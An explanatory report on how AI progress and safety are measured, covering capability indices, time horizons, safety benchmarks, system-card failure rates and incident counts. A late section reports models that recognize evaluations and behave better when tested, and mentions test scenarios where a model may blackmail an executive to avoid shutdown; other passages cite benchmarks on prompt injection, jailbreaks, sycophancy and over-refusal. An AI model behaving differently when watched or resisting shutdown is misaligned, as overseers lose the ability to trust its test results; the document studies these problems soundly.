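### Later values

Because old ECI values can change, a check on the trend has to include the older points. Epoch AI's more recent table gives slightly higher values for the same models:

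| Model | Earlier ECI | Later ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.4 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.0 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |

These changes barely affect the pace. The rise from o1-mini to o3 was 10.3 points in the earlier table and 10.4 in the later one. Epoch AI now puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

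In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 167. GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, scored 17 points lower, so the gain was about 16 points a year. On this index, the best models kept improving at roughly the rate that began in 2024, without a second acceleration.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

All these rates assume that an ECI point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no current measure, including the ECI, meets this condition.

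Lewis divides the problem into two steps. A score has to reflect what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as mathematical ability. Both steps can be approximate if the scores are only used for ranking. Somebody who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four. But it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better, because that claim requires both steps to be almost exact.

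The distances between models on the ECI depend on the S-shaped logistic curve that converts scores into capability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A different curve would give different distances, and the data provide little basis for choosing one curve over another. Lewis points out that in Epoch AI's own comparison, a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve.

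Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem, since the overall picture stays much the same even if ranks replace the ECI values. A more serious problem is that the index assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, allowing only for shifting and stretching. There is little reason to expect chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks to share one shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

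The benchmarks also change along with the models. People design new tests to separate the best current systems, and since 2024 many of these tests have required reasoning in several steps. An invented example shows what this could do to a trend. Suppose that models gain 5 points a year in knowledge and 20 in reasoning, both at a constant rate, and that reasoning makes up a quarter of an index at first and three-quarters later:

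0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75 points a year

0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 20 = 16.25 points a year

The index speeds up by 86%, although neither skill improves any faster than before.

Lewis looked for signs of such a shift by running Epoch AI's published code. Benchmarks from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, meaning they separate models more sharply. Without the setting that keeps estimates from becoming extreme, the slopes were about twice as steep. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because a real acceleration measured with sharper tests would look the same. The flat trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark whose mix of tasks doesn't shift in this way, is consistent with Lewis's argument, but also with Epoch AI's explanations for the trend.

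### Replies to the argument

Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On this view, a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch also says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is an awkward case for this view. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that it may have been twice as large as the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by it. The paper suggested that releases in between had made the improvement less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models were unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the distances come from the curve and need not match anyone's sense of progress.

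Some commenters on the essay wrote that the problem is familiar and manageable. One claimed that basically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Another observed that even temperature has no single natural scale, and that engineers manage by using models that predict a concrete outcome and continuing to test them. A third argued that steady growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same thing in different units, like the log-odds and odds in the table above. This third commenter in effect accepts Lewis's main point, because the choice of unit then determines whether progress looks steady or explosive.

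Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad alternative, since people care about money and jobs directly, but these figures also have problems. One commenter calculated that if Anthropic's revenue growth continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another post on the forum, recommends following concrete milestones and comparing sample outputs from older and newer models side by side.

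The argument is strong against statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast", which name no unit. It is weaker against the statement that the best ECI score has risen faster since 2024, which is true of the index regardless of what capability is. A smoothly curved scale also can't easily explain the pattern, because it would make the ECI keep accelerating, but the ECI has risen at a fairly constant rate for two years. A single shift in the tests around 2024 or a single real change in how companies train models could explain it, and the index alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

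### Time horizons

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress in units of human working time. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and α is the steepness of the curve. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its expected success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore expected to complete only about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work.

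Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, METR describes their pace by a doubling time:

doubling time = days elapsed / log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

The estimated pace of progress depends heavily on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon grows by a factor of roughly 4, 7 or 17 a year. A 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 44 hours at the slowest rate, or roughly one 40-hour week of human work, and to more than 200 hours at the fastest, or roughly five weeks.

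Revising the tasks can also change the measured pace of progress. Epoch AI's table of METR's original results lists time horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. After METR revised its tasks, the January values were 3.5 and 214 minutes. The doubling time between these two models, released 877 days apart, fell from 187 days to 148.

An error in a few recent values does less harm. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, of a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, a model would reach any given horizon about a month later than the uncorrected trend implied. Over two years of data, the doubling time would change by only a few days. For the same reason, timing faster or slower people would have little effect on the estimated pace, as long as their times differed by the same factor on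 every task.

The measure is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Globaia, a website that summarizes AI trends, lists the longest horizon in April 2026 as roughly 17 hours and reports that METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable. METR also described the horizons it published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June as not robust. These horizons therefore can't show whether the pace changed in 2026.

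Lewis argues that horizons in minutes can't be a linear measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if minutes measured capability linearly, one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous work on AI. In doublings, the same update is a gain of 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which is far more believable.

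A model's horizon may grow exponentially even when the model improves steadily, because making a task slightly harder tends to multiply the time a person needs for it rather than add a fixed amount. Lewis finds that every 6 percentage points on METR's tasks correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so a linear rise in scores becomes exponential growth in minutes.

Lewis also questions whether the 2024 acceleration in time horizons is independent of the one in the ECI. METR's tasks are mostly either short single actions (about the easiest quarter of the set) or longer tasks that need many actions in a row. If a task takes ten steps and each must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. An improvement that barely shows on short tasks therefore looks large on long ones.

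According to Lewis, scores on METR's tasks began to rise faster once models passed about 25%, which is where the longer tasks begin. The ECI added more reasoning benchmarks at about the same time. Both accelerations could come from giving harder, multi-step tests to models that are especially good at them.

A measure of ability shouldn't go down when a model does better, but the time horizon can, which supports the concern about the two kinds of task. In Lewis's essay, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about 25% when the data are edited so that the model succeeds at all the short tasks it had failed. The edit makes the fitted curve steeper, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

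This still doesn't show that the acceleration is an artifact. METR measures the difficulty of tasks by timing people, so it doesn't have to estimate difficulty from the models' scores as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's analysis found an acceleration of 40% on METR's measure, compared with 90% on the ECI, and dated it to October 2024, six months later than on the ECI. If the same change in tests caused both accelerations, the differences in size and date would need explaining, though the margins of error are wide enough to allow a shared cause.

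Longer horizons haven't led to equally rapid gains in practice. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software developers first found a slowdown of 20% and later a speedup of about 20%, though these studies have many limitations.

### An index with the right order and the wrong spacing

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the price index whose trend changed after benchmarks with signs of contamination were removed. Zhu wanted to know how quickly the price of AI falls when model quality is held constant. The usual method, which tracks the price of each existing model, showed prices falling by only about 7% a year (0.07 in the logarithm of the price). That method misses most of the improvement because companies tend to release a better model at a similar price rather than cut the price of an old one.

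Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models and combined it with 21,024 posted prices. A regression on these data estimated that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (0.51 in natural logarithms, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). Average posted prices rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from better models. An error in the spacing of the capability scale would therefore directly distort the estimated decline.

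Ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, connect older and newer models on this scale. Zhu tested whether these benchmarks behaved consistently across models released at different times. If a benchmark is easier for newer models than their other scores predict, its questions may have leaked into training data. Six of the nine benchmarks the test could examine showed differences between release groups, which is consistent with contamination but does not prove it.

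Removing those six barely affected the ranking, but the effect on the price trend depended on how Zhu treated uncertainty in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of uncertainty | Reduction in the yearly rate of price decline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| Correction for measurement error | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Random draws of plausible values | 0.17 | −0.32 to 0.67 |

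With single best estimates, the decline went from about 0.89 to 0.38 a year (59% to 32%). The part of the trend due to rising capability shrank by roughly half, while the models kept nearly the same order. The third treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance for the main result, gives a smaller change, with an interval that includes zero. The evidence that the spacing matters is therefore good but not consistent across treatments.

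The study also shows that an average rate can be a poor guide to timing. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models arrived. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so anyone who extended the yearly average into 2026 would have predicted a decline that didn't happen.

The slowdown in Zhu's study was in a price index, not the ECI, and the study's capability scale uses different connecting benchmarks and a different fitting method from the ECI's. The exercise would still be worth repeating on the ECI, because the ECI's older values also depend heavily on benchmarks that developers ran themselves. Even if the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, as in Zhu's study, that would not show that the 90% acceleration is reliable.

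### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to judge whether progress is speeding up, and reports the result in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. One purpose is to detect whether AI systems have begun to accelerate AI research. If they have, each new model should improve on the last by more than the earlier trend predicts.

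The estimate depends on which models the company includes. According to Globaia, METR published an independent assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic on November 5, 2026, and estimated that progress there had about doubled. METR's figure from the benchmark trend was higher than the one in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

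Leaving out unreleased models makes an estimate of the pace of progress easier for outsiders to check, but it can hide the most recent change, which a safety team most needs to notice. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 ECI points a year, and its best released model gained 16 over the past year. The pace has risen by a factor of 1.6. If an unreleased model finished three months later scores 8 points higher, the gain is 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, and the factor becomes 1.9.

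A steeper trend would not show that AI had caused it. More computing power, more staff or a better training method could also steepen it. Outsiders also can't recalculate an index that contains private benchmarks and unreleased models. Globaia reports METR's conclusion that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

### Studies of outdated models

A claim about the pace of AI can also go wrong if it relies on models that were not the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how far the models tested in academic studies trail the leading ones. They searched a database of research papers for terms related to language models and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. Of these, 18,574 met their criteria for studies that test language models, in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education.

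Gringras and Salahshoor were able to compare the ECI of the tested model with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by 4.07 points a year.

The size of the gap depends on when researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated this, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the ECI, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months at 14 points a year, compared with nine months for the main result. The estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models. Either way, the typical paper tested a model that was no longer the best.

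The gap would grow somewhat even if researchers were no slower than before. A study that trails the leading model by eight months is about 5.5 points behind when the index rises by 8.3 points a year, and about 10 points behind when it rises by 15.5. But the faster rise can explain only a one-time increase of about 5 points. A gap that grows by 4 points every year suggests that researchers are also taking longer or choosing cheaper models.

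The delay would do little harm if papers limited their conclusions to the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). A study might find that GPT-4o mini, without tools or extended reasoning, makes poor diagnoses, and a newspaper might report that AI can't diagnose patients. Among papers that studied reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

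Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions are out of date. A weakness found in an old model may still exist in a new one. To make this easier to judge, they propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings, and ask funders to pay for access to current models. Anyone who uses published studies to track progress over time should date each result by the release of the model tested, because dating it by the paper's publication would make AI appear to reach each level of performance months or years later than it did.

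## Safety scores, failure rates and incident counts

A model can score higher on every capability index without becoming safer. People who claim that AI has become safer or more dangerous therefore usually cite safety benchmark scores, the failure rates that developers publish with a new model, or counts of accidents and misuse. All of these can rise or fall while the risk from AI stays the same.

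### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Safety benchmarks test, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests, avoids stereotypes or tells the truth. Some of these tasks are easier for a more capable model. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model that knows more facts will usually avoid more of them. A developer can therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score go up, and announce progress on safety without having worked on safety.

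Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, called this practice "safetywashing" and proposed a test for benchmarks that make it possible. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

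capability score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's standardized score on a benchmark and v is the benchmark's weight in the analysis. The capability score captured 71% of the variation in the 12 scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

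The results differed greatly between benchmarks. In this selection, a higher score always means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
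| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.81. Squaring that figure shows that capability accounts for roughly 66% of the variation in how models rank on TruthfulQA. Everything else, including luck and any work on truthfulness itself, accounts for the remaining third.

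The negative values matter just as much. They mean that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A larger model would therefore tend to look safer on TruthfulQA and less safe on WMDP, so a company that reported only one of them could make safety seem to have improved or worsened, depending on which it chose.

Even the formula used to score a test can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, can be split into two parts:

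Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of P(1 − P)

where P is the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. Suppose that model A always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B always claims to be 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time, so its score is 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.098. Lower is better, so the overconfident model wins because it gets more answers right. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and the calibration error alone.

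### What the correlation leaves open

A safety gain can be real even when safety scores correlate highly with capability. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property can improve with capability, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. A high correlation is therefore evidence against the claim that a company's safety work produced the gain, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model gives fewer false answers.

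A low correlation proves little too, as they also point out. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near 0. With only 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be above about 0.4 or below about -0.4 one time in 20, so the 0.33 for Discrim-Eval could be due to chance. The correlations above 0.8 are far too large to be explained that way.

The "around half" figure also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The main results cover 20 measures for language models, counting the three WMDP subjects as one, and 10 of them have a correlation above 0.4. But those 10 include GPQA, QuALITY, MT-Bench (a test of conversation) and the Arena ratings, which most readers would class as capability tests. Without these four, the share is 6 of 16.

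*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks assess a model's potential for harm, and that by this standard GPT-5 may be worse than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could never have helped anyone design a weapon. Defining safety as the absence of dangerous abilities almost guarantees that safety scores fall as AI progresses, while defining it as good behavior means a dangerous but obedient model can score well.

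### Safety benchmarks that disagree with each other

Newer studies have found the same link to capability and a second problem. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and found that tests of the same safety concept often rank models in nearly unrelated orders. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to 0 or negative. They don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, because "safety" may cover several properties that need not correlate.

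Researchers have found a strong negative relation between refusal and over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect refusal score but be useless. A rise in a refusal score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests.

One of the bias tests, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. The score depends on how equal the predictions are across groups. A model that knows more about actual income differences between groups may make less equal predictions and score worse. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test tended to fall as scores on knowledge benchmarks rose, and that this relationship was stronger than the test's correlation with other bias tests.

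Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of agents, where a wrong action can do more damage than a wrong answer. They compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. R-Judge asks a model to spot unsafe behavior in records of what an agent did, InjecAgent checks whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm checks whether it carries out harmful tasks. Each benchmark had a different winner:

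| Model | R-Judge (safe records recognized as safe) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, although it followed most of the hidden instructions on InjecAgent and labeled 96% of the safe records as unsafe. Its AgentHarm ranking may partly reflect the limited ability of a small model. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that attempts the task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

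R-Judge's usual score has a different flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

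The choice of measure also affected whether R-Judge appeared to be mainly a test of general capability. Among 20 models, the correlation between R-Judge and MMLU scores was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to recognizing safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe ones.

Small samples make such conclusions even less stable. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

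Safety scores can still be useful evidence. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' knowledge, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, which suggests that both tests measure willingness to help with harm. A claim about one behavior, backed by two tests of that behavior, is better supported than a claim about safety in general. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than growth in capability would predict.

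### An average can hide the worst category

Many safety scores are averages over several kinds of harm. Suppose that a benchmark has five categories with the same number of prompts, and that the scores are the percentage of safe answers:

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 88 | 97 |
| Self-harm | 90 | 98 |
| Fraud | 86 | 96 |
| Privacy | 84 | 94 |
| Weapons | 80 | 70 |
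| **Average** | **85.6** | **91.0** |

The average rate of unsafe answers falls from 14.4% to 9%, which a press release could truthfully call a reduction of more than a third, but the new model gives dangerous help with weapons in 30% of cases instead of 20%. Whether the new model is safer overall depends on how bad each harm is, and an equal-weight average ignores this because it counts an insult the same as a recipe for a nerve agent.

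MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, deals with this partly by publishing a grade for each type of hazard alongside the overall grade in AILuminate, its safety benchmark. A group of specially tuned AI models judges the answers. *AILuminate* (2025) acknowledges that the hazard grades also have a weakness. An unsafe answer counts under the hazard of the prompt even if the answer contains a different one, so a racist reply to a question about fraud counts against the fraud grade.

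The grades are also relative. On MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which repeats the safety test with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system. If a later version uses a safer reference system, a model's grade could drop without any change in its answers. MLCommons found that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in ordinary use, so "Very Good" in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a model responds to attempted misuse. MLCommons also warns that the judges' error rates on the jailbreak test are too high for high-stakes decisions.

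### Behind the Future of Life Institute's grades

The best-known composite grades companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts, who each graded the areas closest to their field. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

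Very little of this measures how AI models behave. Four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmarks or sets of benchmarks, all maintained by other organizations. They belong to an area that has nine indicators and makes up 1/6 of the overall grade, so if the experts weighted those nine equally, benchmarks would determine about 7% of the grade. Most of the other indicators concern policies, governance and disclosure. That suits the institute's stated aim of assessing how responsibly companies act, but a better grade doesn't mean a company's models have become safer.

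The institute let the experts decide how to weight the indicators because it wanted them to use their judgment. It acknowledges that this makes the grading less consistent. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

A lack of information can also lower a grade. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and says it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the institute's survey, and returning the survey is one of the indicators. The experts had other complaints about xAI, including gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities, so the missing survey probably explains only part of the fall.

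Changes between editions need similar care. OpenAI fell from C+ in the winter edition to C in the summer edition, but its summer score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+. If five experts graded an area and two of them had scored OpenAI 0.3 higher there, its total would have risen by 2 × 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.02. The summer edition also added an expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Both indicators concern harm, so they could lower a company's grade even if it had changed nothing since winter.

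Other results are less sensitive to such details. Fortune (2025) reported that all eight companies in the winter edition received Ds and Fs for their plans to control future, more powerful systems. In the summer edition, none of the nine got more than a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, which is the most important fact for interpreting them.

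### Comparing two system cards

Developers' own tests are often more relevant than public benchmarks, because a company can test the exact product it is about to release. A company may report in a system card, for instance, that a model gave a harmful answer to 1.2% of dangerous requests. Readers can rarely compare such figures between companies. Stanford HAI looked for published results from seven leading models on nine common benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, and found that most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks. Readers therefore tend to compare a card with the same company's previous one.

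That comparison works only if the test set, the grader and the sampling stayed the same. An invented example shows how much each can matter. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 0.2% of plain requests and to 10% of requests disguised with a jailbreak. Its successor behaves in exactly the same way. In the first card, 10% of the requests are disguised, which gives a failure rate of

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.2%

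If the company adds harder prompts to the second test so that half of the requests are disguised, the rate becomes 5.1%. The new model would appear four times as dangerous, even though only the test improved.

A different grader can have the opposite effect. If the true failure rate is r, the grader catches a share s of the harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

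reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If the true failure rate is 1.2% and a grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the reported rate is 3.1%, and most of the reported failures are false alarms. If the company switches to a grader that also catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless answers, the reported rate falls by nearly half, to 1.6%, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

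Sampling means how many times the company submits each request and what it counts as a failure. In the original test, it submitted each request once. If it submits each one ten times and counts the request as failed when any answer is harmful, the failure rate for disguised requests rises from 10% to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the answers are independent, and the overall rate rises from 1.2% to 8.3%. Both measures are legitimate, the first for a user who asks once and the second for a user who keeps trying.

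Public tables of failure rates can also mislead when the models they cover change. Stanford HAI reports that the top models on a leaderboard for false statements in summaries had error rates of 1.8% to 5.4%, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% a year earlier. The two lists contain different models, so the higher rates don't show that AI became less reliable. A new model card avoids this problem if it also gives the old model's result on the new test, with the new grader and sampling.

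### What zero failures in 1,000 trials means

Some cards report no failures at all in a particular test. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

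The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that would be 30,000 daily failures. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The 30,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it applies only if the test resembles actual use. Safety tests usually consist of dangerous requests, which are rare in practice. If one use in a thousand is dangerous, the model receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day, and the limit is 30 failures. But people may find ways to misuse the model that the test didn't cover, and the formula doesn't account for those.

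The upper limit on the failure rate is higher if the grader misses some harmful answers. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.375%. The limit also rises if the 1,000 trials consist of 100 prompts asked ten times each, because they test a much narrower range of requests than 1,000 different prompts would. In the worst case, it is closer to 3/100. Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, a user who tries 100 times has a 26% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

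Small counts are poor evidence of improvement for the same reason. Suppose one card reports two failures in 1,000 trials and the next reports none in 1,000. If the models were equally safe, each failure would have been equally likely to occur in either test, so both would fall in the first a quarter of the time.

### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

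The effect on a reported failure rate depends on how often a model recognizes the test and how much its behavior changes when it does. Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time when it takes a situation for real and 1% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60% of the test cases, its measured failure rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

A newer model with the same two failure rates recognizes 90% of the cases, so its measured rate is 1.9%. The card would show a fall of nearly 60%, but both models would fail 10% of the time in real use. Running more trials wouldn't correct this, because the error affects every trial in the same direction.

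The bias could also go the other way. Some tests put a model in an obviously fictional story, for instance by giving it a chance to blackmail an executive who wants to shut it down. A model that recognizes the fiction might play along and do something it wouldn't do to a real person. Readers therefore can't infer how far a particular score is off, or in which direction, from the fact that some models can recognize tests. But that fact is a reason to trust a low failure rate less when the test cases look artificial.

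### How incident databases collect cases

Incident counts record what happened in the world rather than results on artificial tests. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index uses two sources for these counts. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit reports, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the case to count. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search news reports in many languages for incidents.

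The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. That was the monitor's highest monthly figure, and it averaged 326 a month over six months. Combining the two sources in one chart would create a false surge in incidents.

Stanford HAI relies mainly on the AI Incident Database because it considers the database's records more reliable and stable. Careful editing slows the addition of new cases and leaves the database with mostly well-publicized incidents from English-language media. Both sources show a sharp rise in incidents, which Stanford HAI presents as a consistent picture, but they aren't independent because both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

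A recorded incident is the last step in a chain, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported × share of reports accepted

Any of the four can raise the count. If use of AI doubled between 2024 and 2025 while reporting and editing stayed the same, the rise from 233 to 362 incidents would mean that harms per use fell by 22%. If journalists covered a 50% larger share of the harms, the count would have risen from 233 to 350 without any additional harm, which is nearly the whole increase. Without good figures for use and coverage, the count is evidence that more AI incidents reach the public, but not that AI systems have become more dangerous.

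The editors' rules matter because AI is now involved in so much. Stanford HAI describes one incident in which fake websites imitated Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, and stole customers' payment details. Criminals made fake shops long before they had AI, though AI tools make the job faster. The editors' threshold determines whether such a case counts, and lowering it slightly could add a great many cases of ordinary fraud.

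A count also gives every incident the same weight. Stanford HAI's other examples are the antisemitic messages that xAI's chatbot Grok posted in July 2025 and a wave of romance scams in China that used fake videos of the actor Jin Dong. Each involved many messages or many victims. An editor could reasonably record the scams as one incident or as dozens, which would change the total.

The published totals also change over time. The AI Incident Database keeps adding cases from past years, and Stanford HAI warns that its figures may no longer match the database's. The most recent year is usually the least complete, because editors have had less time to process its cases. Comparing an early count for one year with a nearly complete count for the year before will therefore understate the growth.

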